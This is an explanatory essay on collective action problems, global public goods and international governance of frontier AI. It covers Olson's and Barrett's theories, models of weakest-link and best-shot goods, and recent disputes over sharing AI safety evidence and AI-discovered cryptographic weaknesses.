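# Collective action problems in AI, global public goods and the case for international governance of frontier systems

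## Public goods and why groups fail to supply them

A collective action problem arises when each actor, following its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Examples include fishing fleets that each take what they can from a shrinking stock and countries that each wait for others to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Many people who study AI governance think AI presents the same kind of problem. Safe AI would benefit nearly everyone, but a company or state that takes extra care pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. If every developer reasons this way, all may take less care than they would jointly choose. Some scholars and officials conclude that only international rules can make up the shortfall, while others think such rules would fail or do damage of their own.

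The concern is mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can afford to build them. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. Meta and xAI are also American. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and the best-known European one is Mistral AI, in France. The American and Chinese governments therefore have legal authority over most of these companies, but neither has authority over the other country's companies.

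The theory behind the concern is a good deal older than AI. It starts from a classification of goods.

### Four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if it is practical to keep people from using it. Paul Samuelson brought rivalry into modern economics in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* recounts. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of goods.

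| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | International example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | A barrel of exported oil |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema | A free-trade area |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Free kerbside parking | Fish stocks on the high seas |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | Slowing climate change |

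When a public good benefits people in most or all countries, economists call it a global public good. If Denmark emits one tonne less carbon dioxide, Peru avoids as much warming as Denmark does, but Denmark has no way to charge Peru for the benefit.

The boundaries between these kinds of goods shift. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology allowed broadcasters to exclude listeners who had not paid. Law matters as much as technology. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues go further in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, treating publicness as largely a social choice because societies have repeatedly moved goods between public and private. On that view, it is always fair to ask who decided that a good should be public and for whom.

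A public good for one group can harm another. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) pointed out that military spending can be a public good to one country and a "public bad" to its neighbour. People also cannot opt out of a public good. Once an army exists, it defends pacifists as much as everyone else.

Public goods are closely tied to externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people other than the one who acts, such as smoke from a factory or the pollination an orchard owner gets from a neighbour's bees. Whoever pays for a public good creates an external benefit for everyone else who uses it, and has no ordinary way to charge them.

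### How much a group should supply, and how much it does

Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a group ought to have. With bread, each loaf feeds one buyer, so it is worth baking another loaf as long as some single buyer values it above its cost. A street lamp lights the way for all the residents at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Supply is efficient at the point where that sum, for one more unit, has fallen to the cost of one more unit:

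MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, that is, the value to that person of one more unit. There are n people, and MC is the marginal cost. This is the Samuelson condition. A contributor who acts alone and counts only its own benefit follows a different rule, and stops where

MBᵢ = MC

A contributor acting alone considers only their own benefit from a public good and leaves out everyone else's. Since an extra unit is usually worth less the more there is already, they stop before supplying as much as would be best for the group.

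Suppose that five states can each spend money on safety, and that every dollar, whoever spends it, returns 40 cents of benefit to each of the five. The group gains two dollars for each dollar it spends. The state that does the spending gets back 40 cents and loses 60. Nothing the others do alters this. If all five spend a dollar, each receives 5 × $0.40 = $2.00 and comes out a dollar ahead. But if one of them keeps its dollar while the other four spend theirs, it still receives 4 × $0.40 = $1.60, which is 60 cents better than joining in. Each state does this sum, none contributes, and all five end up with nothing where each could have gained a dollar. (The example takes it that contributions simply add up, which is not true of every public good.)

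Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, and it requires neither malice nor confusion. Olson insisted that the problem remains even when a group agrees unanimously on what it wants and how to get it. He also thought it was worse in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of any benefit they pay for and organising everyone costs more. In a passage Olson cites, David Hume had made a similar argument two centuries earlier. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

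Real people free-ride less than the five states do. In a typical laboratory version, ten students each receive 10 euros and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each euro contributed returns only 20 cents to the student who gave it, so a purely selfish player would give nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions are usually between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. They fall as the game goes on, though never to zero, and rise if the players can talk face to face. One explanation for the decline is that many people give only as long as others do.

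The experiments therefore support the prediction that people contribute too little, though not that they contribute nothing. It is less clear how much of the students' generosity companies and governments would show, since a student risks ten euros and answers to nobody for losing them.

### When one member is big enough to pay alone

Suppose instead that one of the five states is much larger than the rest, so that each dollar of safety spending returns $1.20 to it and still 40 cents to each of the other four. The large state will spend on safety even if nobody else does, because it gains 20 cents on every dollar it spends.

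Olson called a group like this "privileged": at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even at its own full expense. His test is whether, for some member i,

Fᵢ > C / V

where V is the value of the good to the whole group, C is its total cost and Fᵢ is the fraction of the value that goes to member i. With five equal states each gets a fifth of the value, while the cost is half the value, and so every one of them fails the test. The large state in the second version gets $1.20 out of $2.80, or 43 per cent, against a cost of 36 per cent, and passes.

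A privileged group gets some of the good, but normally too little. Returns tend to fall as spending rises, and the large state will stop when its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. If the other states' returns have fallen in the same proportion, that dollar is still worth about $2.33 to all five states together, so the group would gain from a good deal more spending. The small states will not provide it, because their own return has dropped to 33 cents on the dollar and they already enjoy what the large state bought. Olson called this a tendency toward "exploitation" of the great by the small, and apologised in a footnote for the word's moral overtones. The large state cannot easily bargain for larger contributions, because its only threat is to spend less, which would hurt it too, and Olson doubted that the others would believe it.

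Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, modelled the common purpose of an alliance as a public good. They concluded that an alliance will devote too little to this purpose and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share. The figures they presented from NATO and the United Nations fit the theory. However, a large country's army also serves purposes unrelated to its allies, so unequal spending alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to free-riding.

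### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A table can show the problem when there are only two parties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob and Sally can each choose whether to pay for a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If both pay, they split the cost. The first number in each cell is Bob's gain, and the second is Sally's.

| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
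|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If Sally pays, Bob gets 100 by not paying and 25 by paying. If she does not, he gets 0 by not paying and loses 50 by paying. Bob does better by not paying in both cases, and the same is true for Sally. So neither pays and both get 0, though both would prefer the 25 they would each get if both paid. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice.

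This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 and had two colleagues play a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker explained the game to an audience of psychologists with a story about two prisoners who each have a reason to confess no matter what the other does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

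*Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, models two allied countries that can each defend the whole region or only their own territory. Defending the region is worth B to each country and costs C in total. It is worthwhile for the pair if B is more than half of C, but they face a prisoner's dilemma if B is also less than C. Once B exceeds C, either country would rather defend the region alone than leave it undefended, which makes the two a small privileged group. Even then, each would prefer that the other pay, and both may hold out for a while in the hope that the other will.

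Some failures to cooperate are stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The essay *The Stag Hunt* gives them 4 points each if both go for the stag and 1 each if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, since 4 beats 2 when the other hunts the stag and 1 beats 0 when the other hunts hares. The game therefore has a good equilibrium and a bad one, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has only the bad one. Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* notes that some commentators see international climate agreements as stag hunts.

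This difference affects what an agreement has to do. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag if there is more than a one in three chance that the other will too, so the hunters need reassurance. Reassurance would not get Bob to pay, because if he becomes certain that Sally will pay, he expects 100 instead of 25 and still keeps his money. His payoffs have to change. If the two will meet repeatedly, fear of losing Sally's future cooperation may be enough. Otherwise, a penalty is needed. A fine of 80 for not paying would make paying the better choice whatever Sally did, and if the fine applied to both of them, both would pay and neither would owe the fine.

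Both games also assume that everyone wants the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that this is often false because many public goods leave some people worse off, which makes the dispute about fairness as well as who contributes.

### Taxes and law at home, neither between states

Within a country, a government can fine people who don't contribute to a public good, or it can collect the money as tax. Adam Smith thought the sovereign had a duty to provide public works that benefit a whole society but would never repay an individual who built them. John Stuart Mill thought nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless a compulsory levy reimbursed them. Governments usually address harmful externalities through legal limits and liability, so that a factory owner who saves money by polluting a river is liable for the damage.

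Olson observed that no major state in modern history had managed to support itself on voluntary contributions. He took taxation as the hardest test of his theory because the nation state should be the organisation most able to survive on them. It can appeal to patriotism and a common culture, and it provides the law and order its citizens need.

Compulsion is difficult because a government cannot see how much each citizen values a public good, and citizens whose tax bill depends on their answer have a reason to understate it. Compulsion is also not always necessary. Ship owners paid for many British lighthouses through dues at the ports. A harbour could turn away those who refused, so charging for a private good, use of the harbour, funded a public one. Social norms can also help, as when people pick up litter without a policeman watching. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most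 of these substitutes for compulsion will probably work better among neighbours than across the globe.

No world government exists to make states contribute to public goods. The United Nations cannot tax its members, so it asks them for dues, and a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the General Assembly. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto either. A treaty binds only the states that choose to join it, and many treaties let them leave.

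Olson's theory gives a reason to think states could cooperate on AI safety. The billions of people who would benefit from safe AI are what he called a "latent" group, too large for anyone to notice whether a given member contributes. The states and companies that would have to develop AI carefully are far fewer, perhaps a dozen or two, and they watch one another closely. Olson called groups of about this size "intermediate". No member gains enough to supply the good alone, but each can see whether the others are contributing. He thought such a group might or might not get its public good, but would never get it without some coordination. Coordination would be unnecessary if the United States or China valued a good enough to supply it alone, which will be true of some AI-related goods and not others.

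## Which goods connected with AI are global public goods

In the example of the five states, a dollar of safety spending did the same good whoever spent it. But much of what people want from AI developers is not simply the sum of everyone's contributions. Every laboratory in the world can benefit from one good piece of safety research, and a careless laboratory can undo the care of the others. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* therefore classifies AI-related goods by whether they are rival or excludable and whether their supply depends on one actor or several.

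### Sum, minimum and maximum

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways contributions to a public good can combine. Let X be the amount of the good that everyone gets, and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the amounts that n parties contribute.

- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 1. They get 9 units of a total-effort good, 1 of a weakest-link good or 5 of a best-shot good. If one state then contributes another unit, everyone gains from a total-effort good, whichever state it is. The extra unit is wasted on a weakest-link good unless it comes from the state that gave 1, and on a best-shot good unless it comes from the state that gave 5.

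Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, recount Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a dike around a circular island. The lowest stretch of the dike determines how safe all the islanders are. A best-shot good is more like a cure that several research teams are looking for, where the most successful team finds it for everyone.

Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply is milder for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and worse for best-shot goods. An islander who skimps on the dike gains little from free-riding because their own house floods too. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that two islanders match each other's dike height until the less willing one stops, usually somewhat below the best height for the pair. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing, and the largest contributor still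 counts only their own benefit.

The mild result for weakest links depends on the islanders settling on a high dike. Since nobody gains by building above the lowest stretch, any height they all match is stable, including no dike at all. This is the stag hunt again, with more than two levels of effort. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when each party alone knows what its contribution costs. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports laboratory results close to the theory for all three rules when players moved in turn, but only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal when they chose at the same time.

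Many goods fall between these rules. Hirshleifer's correction includes a formula for such cases, in which the contributions are in order from smallest to largest and each has a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The level of a public good can be modelled as a weighted sum of contributions, ranked from smallest to largest, where w₁ is the weight on the smallest. If every weight is 1, the level depends on total effort. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, it depends only on the weakest link. Arce and Sandler call a good "weaker-link" if every contribution helps but the smallest helps most. For example, with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 1, 3 and 5 give 1 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 3.75. For a "better-shot" good, the largest contribution helps most, and reversing the weights gives 0.25 + 1.5 + 5 = 6.75. They think that the pure extremes, weakest-link and best-shot, are uncommon among problems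 that cross borders.

### Barrett's five types

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these ideas to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added two types, mutual restraint and coordination. AI Impacts (2016), a research group concerned with the long-term course of AI, reprinted his conclusions in an essay on superintelligence. In shortened form they are:

| Type | Example | Why states must cooperate | Must they share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
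|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best shot) | Asteroid defence | Often, to decide what to do and who pays | Yes, if they supply it jointly | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication | To set universal minimum standards | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort (total effort) | Slowing climate change | To settle what each state must do | Yes, with rich states helping poorer ones | Yes |
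| Mutual restraint | Bans on nuclear tests | To agree what nobody may do | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | To choose a common standard | No | No, once enough states take part |

A best-shot good is the easiest of these to get without a treaty. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett applies what amounts to Olson's test for a privileged group to goods that states get either whole or not at all: the good will probably be supplied if the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the cost. Polio vaccines passed the test because the United States alone gained enough from them, and the rest of the world then used them too. Where no country gains enough alone but all of them together do, they have to share the cost, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Vaccines for tropical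 diseases often fail the test because the countries that could pay for the research face little risk from the diseases.

Mutual restraint differs from the first three categories because it describes what states contribute, not how their contributions combine. Barrett treats protection of the ozone layer as both a total-effort good and an example of restraint. If 5, 3 and 1 measure how far three states hold back from something harmful, the result may be 9 if each lapse does a little damage, or 1 if the worst lapse does all of it. Restraint needs no budget, so states may have no expenses to share, but each may do best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

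The size of the contributions to a coordination good may not matter. If three states use incompatible technical standards numbered 5, 3 and 1, they get nothing, but if they all use the same standard, they do as well with standard 1 as with standard 5. A state that leaves a common standard mostly hurts itself. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents with traffic from its neighbours, and it did not need a treaty to compel it.

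### Superintelligence in Barrett's scheme

The AI Impacts essay treated "friendly AI", a safe superintelligence that serves all of humanity, as a global public good and divided it into parts. One part is the technical problem of giving such a system the right values and keeping it under control. The essay classed this as a "single best effort" good, like asteroid defence. Some government would probably make a serious attempt at it out of self-interest, provided that governments were not racing each other.

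The other part is political, because leaders whose government controlled a superintelligence might keep the benefits for their own country or allies. Preventing this requires mutual restraint, and the essay described the problem as among the most worrying. Other countries would see any state building a superintelligence as a threat, so they might start a race and cut back on safety to win it. The essay called a world government unlikely to arrive in time and suggested treaties and norms instead. Its model was the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945, even when using them would have brought a military advantage.

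The essay assumed that governments would lead the work, though it noted that industry was leading in 2016, as it still is. Industry's lead weakens the optimistic half of the essay's argument. A government would count the benefit of a safe system to its whole population, so B₁ could easily exceed C, but a company counts what it can earn or avoid losing, and might turn down research that any large country would find worth funding.

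Comparing a method for controlling AI systems to asteroid deflection overstates how widely the method protects people. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe from it, but a control method protects people only from the AI systems whose developers use it. Finding the method is a best-shot problem, but applying it is closer to a weakest-link problem.

### Sorting the goods that AI safety needs

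The scheme sorts the most discussed AI-related goods roughly as follows. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Good | Type | Similar case outside AI | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Best shot | Polio vaccines | Developers must also use them |
| Risk monitoring | Better-shot or weakest link | Watching the atmosphere, or disease surveillance | It depends on what there is to watch |
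| Restraint in development | Mutual restraint | Bans on nuclear tests | One breach may or may not spoil the whole |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link | Securing nuclear materials | Some weights matter far more than others |
| Technical standards | Coordination | Standards for measuring time | Costly standards tempt developers to cheat |
| A low risk of catastrophe | Mixed | A low risk of world war | It depends on all the goods above |

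The clearest disagreement is over monitoring. Arce and Sandler class atmospheric monitoring and treaty verification as better-shot goods, since the best observer contributes most and others add a little. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues class monitoring as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Both can be right, depending on whether outsiders have access to the model. If a model is on public sale, one excellent team can test it and publish the results. If a company is training a model in secret, the best testers in another country may not know it exists, and much depends on the authorities where the company operates.

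These writers also treat standards differently. Barrett's examples are standards that states want to share, like a common unit of time. Blomquist and colleagues place safety assessment standards under aggregate effort and warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. A shared format for reporting AI accidents would be a coordination good in Barrett's sense, but a shared requirement to test each model for six months would not, because a developer that ignored it would gain six months.

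The security of model weights is probably a weaker-link good, the category in which Arce and Sandler place protection against computer viruses. If two laboratories have equally capable models, a thief will target the one with worse security, so extra protection at the other achieves little. But if one laboratory's model is far ahead, its own security matters a great deal, however careless its rivals are.

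A low risk of catastrophe has the best claim to be a global public good. If a disaster would reach every country, then a country that did nothing to prevent it benefits from its absence as much as one that did a great deal, and uses none of the benefit up. How contributions to it combine is less obvious. Suppose three developers have independent chances of 5, 3 and 1 per cent of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is

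0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.912

so the risk is about 8.8 per cent, nearly the sum of the three. Cutting any one developer's risk by a percentage point helps by almost the same amount, which looks like total effort. The weakest link appears in two other ways. However careful the others become, the risk cannot fall below the 5 per cent of the riskiest developer, and that developer may well have the cheapest improvements left to make.

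### The good and the tools that supply it

Blomquist and 15 co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, tried to identify the public good in AI safety. They first distinguished a core good from the tools that supply it. In climate policy, the core good is a stable climate, and agreements to cut emissions are tools. In pandemic prevention, the core good is the conditions for human health, and the tools include medical knowledge and early warning systems. For AI, one candidate for the core good is safe and controllable systems, with tests and emergency procedures among the tools.

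AI safety can be a global public good even though people buy, sell and guard most of what produces it. Computing power, research money and specialists are all rival and excludable. A safety technique is non-rival, but its inventor can exclude others by keeping it secret or patenting it. If a company uses a secret technique to make its own model less dangerous, other developers can't use the technique, but the company cannot prevent their countries from benefiting from the lower risk.

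The paper sets out seven versions of the core good. Four reflect international statements: safe and controllable AI systems, shared knowledge of what AI can do and what its risks are, effective governance, and a fair capacity to develop AI. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested the other three: human autonomy and dignity, collective expertise in safety, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. Blomquist and colleagues did not choose among the seven but suggested that combining several could help.

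These goods do not all fit the definition equally well. Development capacity fits badly, because a chip doing one country's work cannot do another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access. The paper describes the non-excludable side of this good as basic AI capabilities being "available to all", but that is a goal and does not show that suppliers would find exclusion impractical. Kaul and colleagues would answer, correctly, that societies can choose to make a good public, but somebody still has to make that choice and pay for it.

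Human autonomy is hard to classify as a global public good for a different reason. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, criticised Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on some uses of genetic technology. He wanted to distinguish what people collectively want from what a moral theory holds to be desirable. Few people want an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about how many decisions to hand over to machines, so one country may see a policy as protecting autonomy while another sees it as an obstacle to progress.

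Blomquist and colleagues identified three tensions in treating AI safety as a global public good:

- **Responsibility.** Safety needs broad cooperation, but calling it everyone's job could let the few companies and states that build frontier AI off the hook.
- **Capabilities.** Safety research can make AI more powerful. Incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Work on making systems more reliable, or on supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided, is much harder to separate, so a state may hesitate to share it with a rival.
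- **Development.** Safety requirements could slow poorer countries' use of AI. In climate talks a similar worry led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which asks more of some countries than of others.

A method that both prevents accidents and improves performance is a public good to people worried about accidents, but it may be what Olson called a public bad to a government worried about a rival.

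### Different statements, different goods

In September 2024 three groups used the phrase "global public good" about AI, and each meant something different by it.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls safety a global public good because losing control of advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It asks states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from the contest over capabilities. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued the statement after meeting in Venice. Its members include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

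Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson also sponsored *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which 19 others signed. Its third point, headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", concerns systems that benefit humanity and help improve health and education. Blomquist and colleagues take the declaration's main public good to be scientific knowledge. This reading fits the title and much of the text, but the heading applies the term "public good" to AI itself.

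The executive summary of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, treats pooled scientific knowledge about AI as the public good. The body recommended an international scientific panel to collect that knowledge and an exchange where organisations could compare technical standards.

These meanings are easily confused. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's report on the Venice meeting for the magazine *Noema*, described the meeting's result as common ground for "regulating AI as a global public good", although the scientists had applied the phrase to safety. The difference matters in practice because a government that accepts safety as a public good might want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, while one that sees AI itself as a public good would want to spread them.

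### Is AI capability itself a public good?

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes the broader claim that AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity". A year later, *AI Should Be an International Public Good That Benefits All Humanity* (Wang, Yu and Liu, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, quoted President Xi Jinping as saying that AI "should be" such a good. The second wording is easier to defend because it states an aim.

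AI capability only partly fits the definition of a public good, which must be both non-rival and non-excludable. It is largely non-rival, because a company can serve its millionth customer with the same weights as its first, although each answer uses some electricity and computing time. But it is excludable. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, which makes these models club goods, like films in a cinema. The developers can turn away anyone who does not pay, breaks their terms or lives in a country they do not serve. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both leave mainland China off their lists of supported countries.

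Developers can also decide who gets a model first, or at all. In 2019 OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 and held the full version back for about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Governments restrict access too. In October 2022 the United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Blomquist and colleagues note that the Biden administration moved to further restrict transfers of AI technology in January 2025, and suggest that such measures could split the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

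However, exclusion can fail suddenly. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta then had no practical way to get the copies back.

Models whose developers deliberately release the weights come much closer to being public goods. One person's download leaves no less for others, and developers cannot take back copies that people have already made. Wang and colleagues put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Xue and Chen (2026), in *Leading Global AI Governance with a Rich Supply of International Public Goods*, also in *People's Daily*, describe such models as technological public goods and argue that they let countries that cannot train frontier models adapt existing ones. Xue and Chen name Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the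 largest open model so far. Both articles promote Chinese policy, but the economic point applies to open models from any country.

Open weights still do not let everyone use a model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips and the electricity to run them are private goods. Xue and Chen themselves cite figures showing that nearly 2.6 billion people had no internet connection at the end of 2024. The supply of open models is also less secure than that of most public goods, because a company that released its last model can withhold the next one. Criminals cannot be excluded either, so the same open model can be a public good for a hospital and a public bad for fraud victims.

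Published scientific results come closest to being pure global public goods. A proof or a measurement does not wear out, and once it is published, nobody can practically keep other countries from learning it. Barrett lists knowledge among the best-shot goods, and his 2006 chapter cites an estimate that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a single year. Readers need training and equipment to use a result, just as they need chips to run a model. A result becomes a public good only when someone publishes it, and a laboratory that discovers a better way to test its models, or a new way they can fail, can keep the finding as a trade secret.

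## Why safety knowledge and warnings are shared too little

One good safety method can serve every developer in the world, so when several developers could produce it, each has a reason to wait for another to do the work. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

### Waiting for someone else to do the work

Suppose that any of n developers can produce a safety method at a cost of 1, and that the method is then worth 2 to each of them. A developer that produces it nets 2 − 1 = 1, while one that abstains gets 2 if another developer produces it and 0 if nobody does. Each developer would rather pay the whole cost than go without the method, so every member meets Olson's condition for a privileged group.

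The group can still fail. If everyone expected one particular developer to do the work, that developer would do it and the rest would abstain, but nothing in the game settles which developer it should be. Suppose they are all alike and must choose at the same moment without talking. In the only equilibrium where they all behave alike, each abstains with a probability p that makes working and abstaining pay equally well:

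1 = 2 × (1 − pⁿ⁻¹)

Here pⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others abstain. It has to equal 1/2, so

p = (1/2)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that nobody does the work is pⁿ.

| Developers | Chance that a given one abstains | Chance that nobody does the work | Chance that two or more do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 21% |
| 6 | 87% | 44% | 18% |

A larger group has more possible volunteers, but each is so much more likely to abstain that the group is more likely to get nothing. As the group grows, the chance that nobody produces the method approaches 50 per cent, which is the ratio of its cost to its value. If the method were worth 10 to each developer instead of 2, that chance would be only 1 per cent with two developers and about 6 per cent with six. The dilemma is therefore worst for work whose cost is a large share of what any one developer would gain from it.

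Real developers differ from the ones in the game, mostly in ways that help. They can talk to each other, and choosing a volunteer should not be hard, because the volunteer would get 1, which is what every developer can expect on average without an agreement, and the others would get 2. Developers also act over months rather than all at once, so one that sees nobody working on a problem can still start late. The group then gets the method later, which can be harmful when AI is improving quickly. Some developers also need a method more than others, so they have less reason to wait.

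The problem is worse in practice than in the game, where any developer that produces a method also gives it to everyone. A real developer can use a method on its own models and keep it secret. When it decides whether to publish, it has already paid for the research, so the cost of 1 no longer affects its choice. It gains from publishing if rivals' models become less likely to cause a disaster that would also harm it, and it loses if publishing helps those rivals catch up. If it estimates the gain at 0.5 and the loss at 0.6, it will keep the method secret, however much the others would have benefited.

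### Findings that help rivals build stronger systems

A developer can lose a lot by publishing safety research, because such research often makes AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, hoping it would help with goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

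The evidence behind a warning can also help a company's rivals. To convince outsiders that AI is speeding up its research, a company has to show them what has sped up and how, which its competitors would also like to know. This limited what outsiders could learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

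METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether any findings depended heavily on them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, summarised the conclusions in a letter to a British House of Commons committee. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

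Outsiders can therefore read the warning but cannot check most of the best evidence for it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when second opinions are most useful. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

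The House of Commons committee had asked for the full report. On 4 December 2026 White refused, saying the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said the committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

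Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be good, since publishing the evidence would add to the danger if it sped up other developers. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the text was deleted for each purpose. The argument is weaker against Byrne's second request, for confidential access, because Anthropic had already trusted METR with the material. Confidential access would make the evidence a club good, shared among a few people whose job is to judge it. Each new reader adds some risk of a leak, but sharing the evidence with a committee of legislators is much less risky than sharing it with the whole industry.

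### The weaknesses in cryptography

Some knowledge protects people when it reaches those who need it but endangers them when anyone can use it. For example, people who run computer systems need to know about a flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, so that they can replace the faulty method. But thieves and spies can use a full description of the flaw to exploit it.

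Security findings are sometimes easy to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic described two attacks that its researchers had found using an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system then in use, so the company could publish the details.

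The next discoveries were more dangerous. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

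Besides wanting discretion, the US government had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The article reported that it was unclear whether all of them did. Google had also reported progress, though less of it. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

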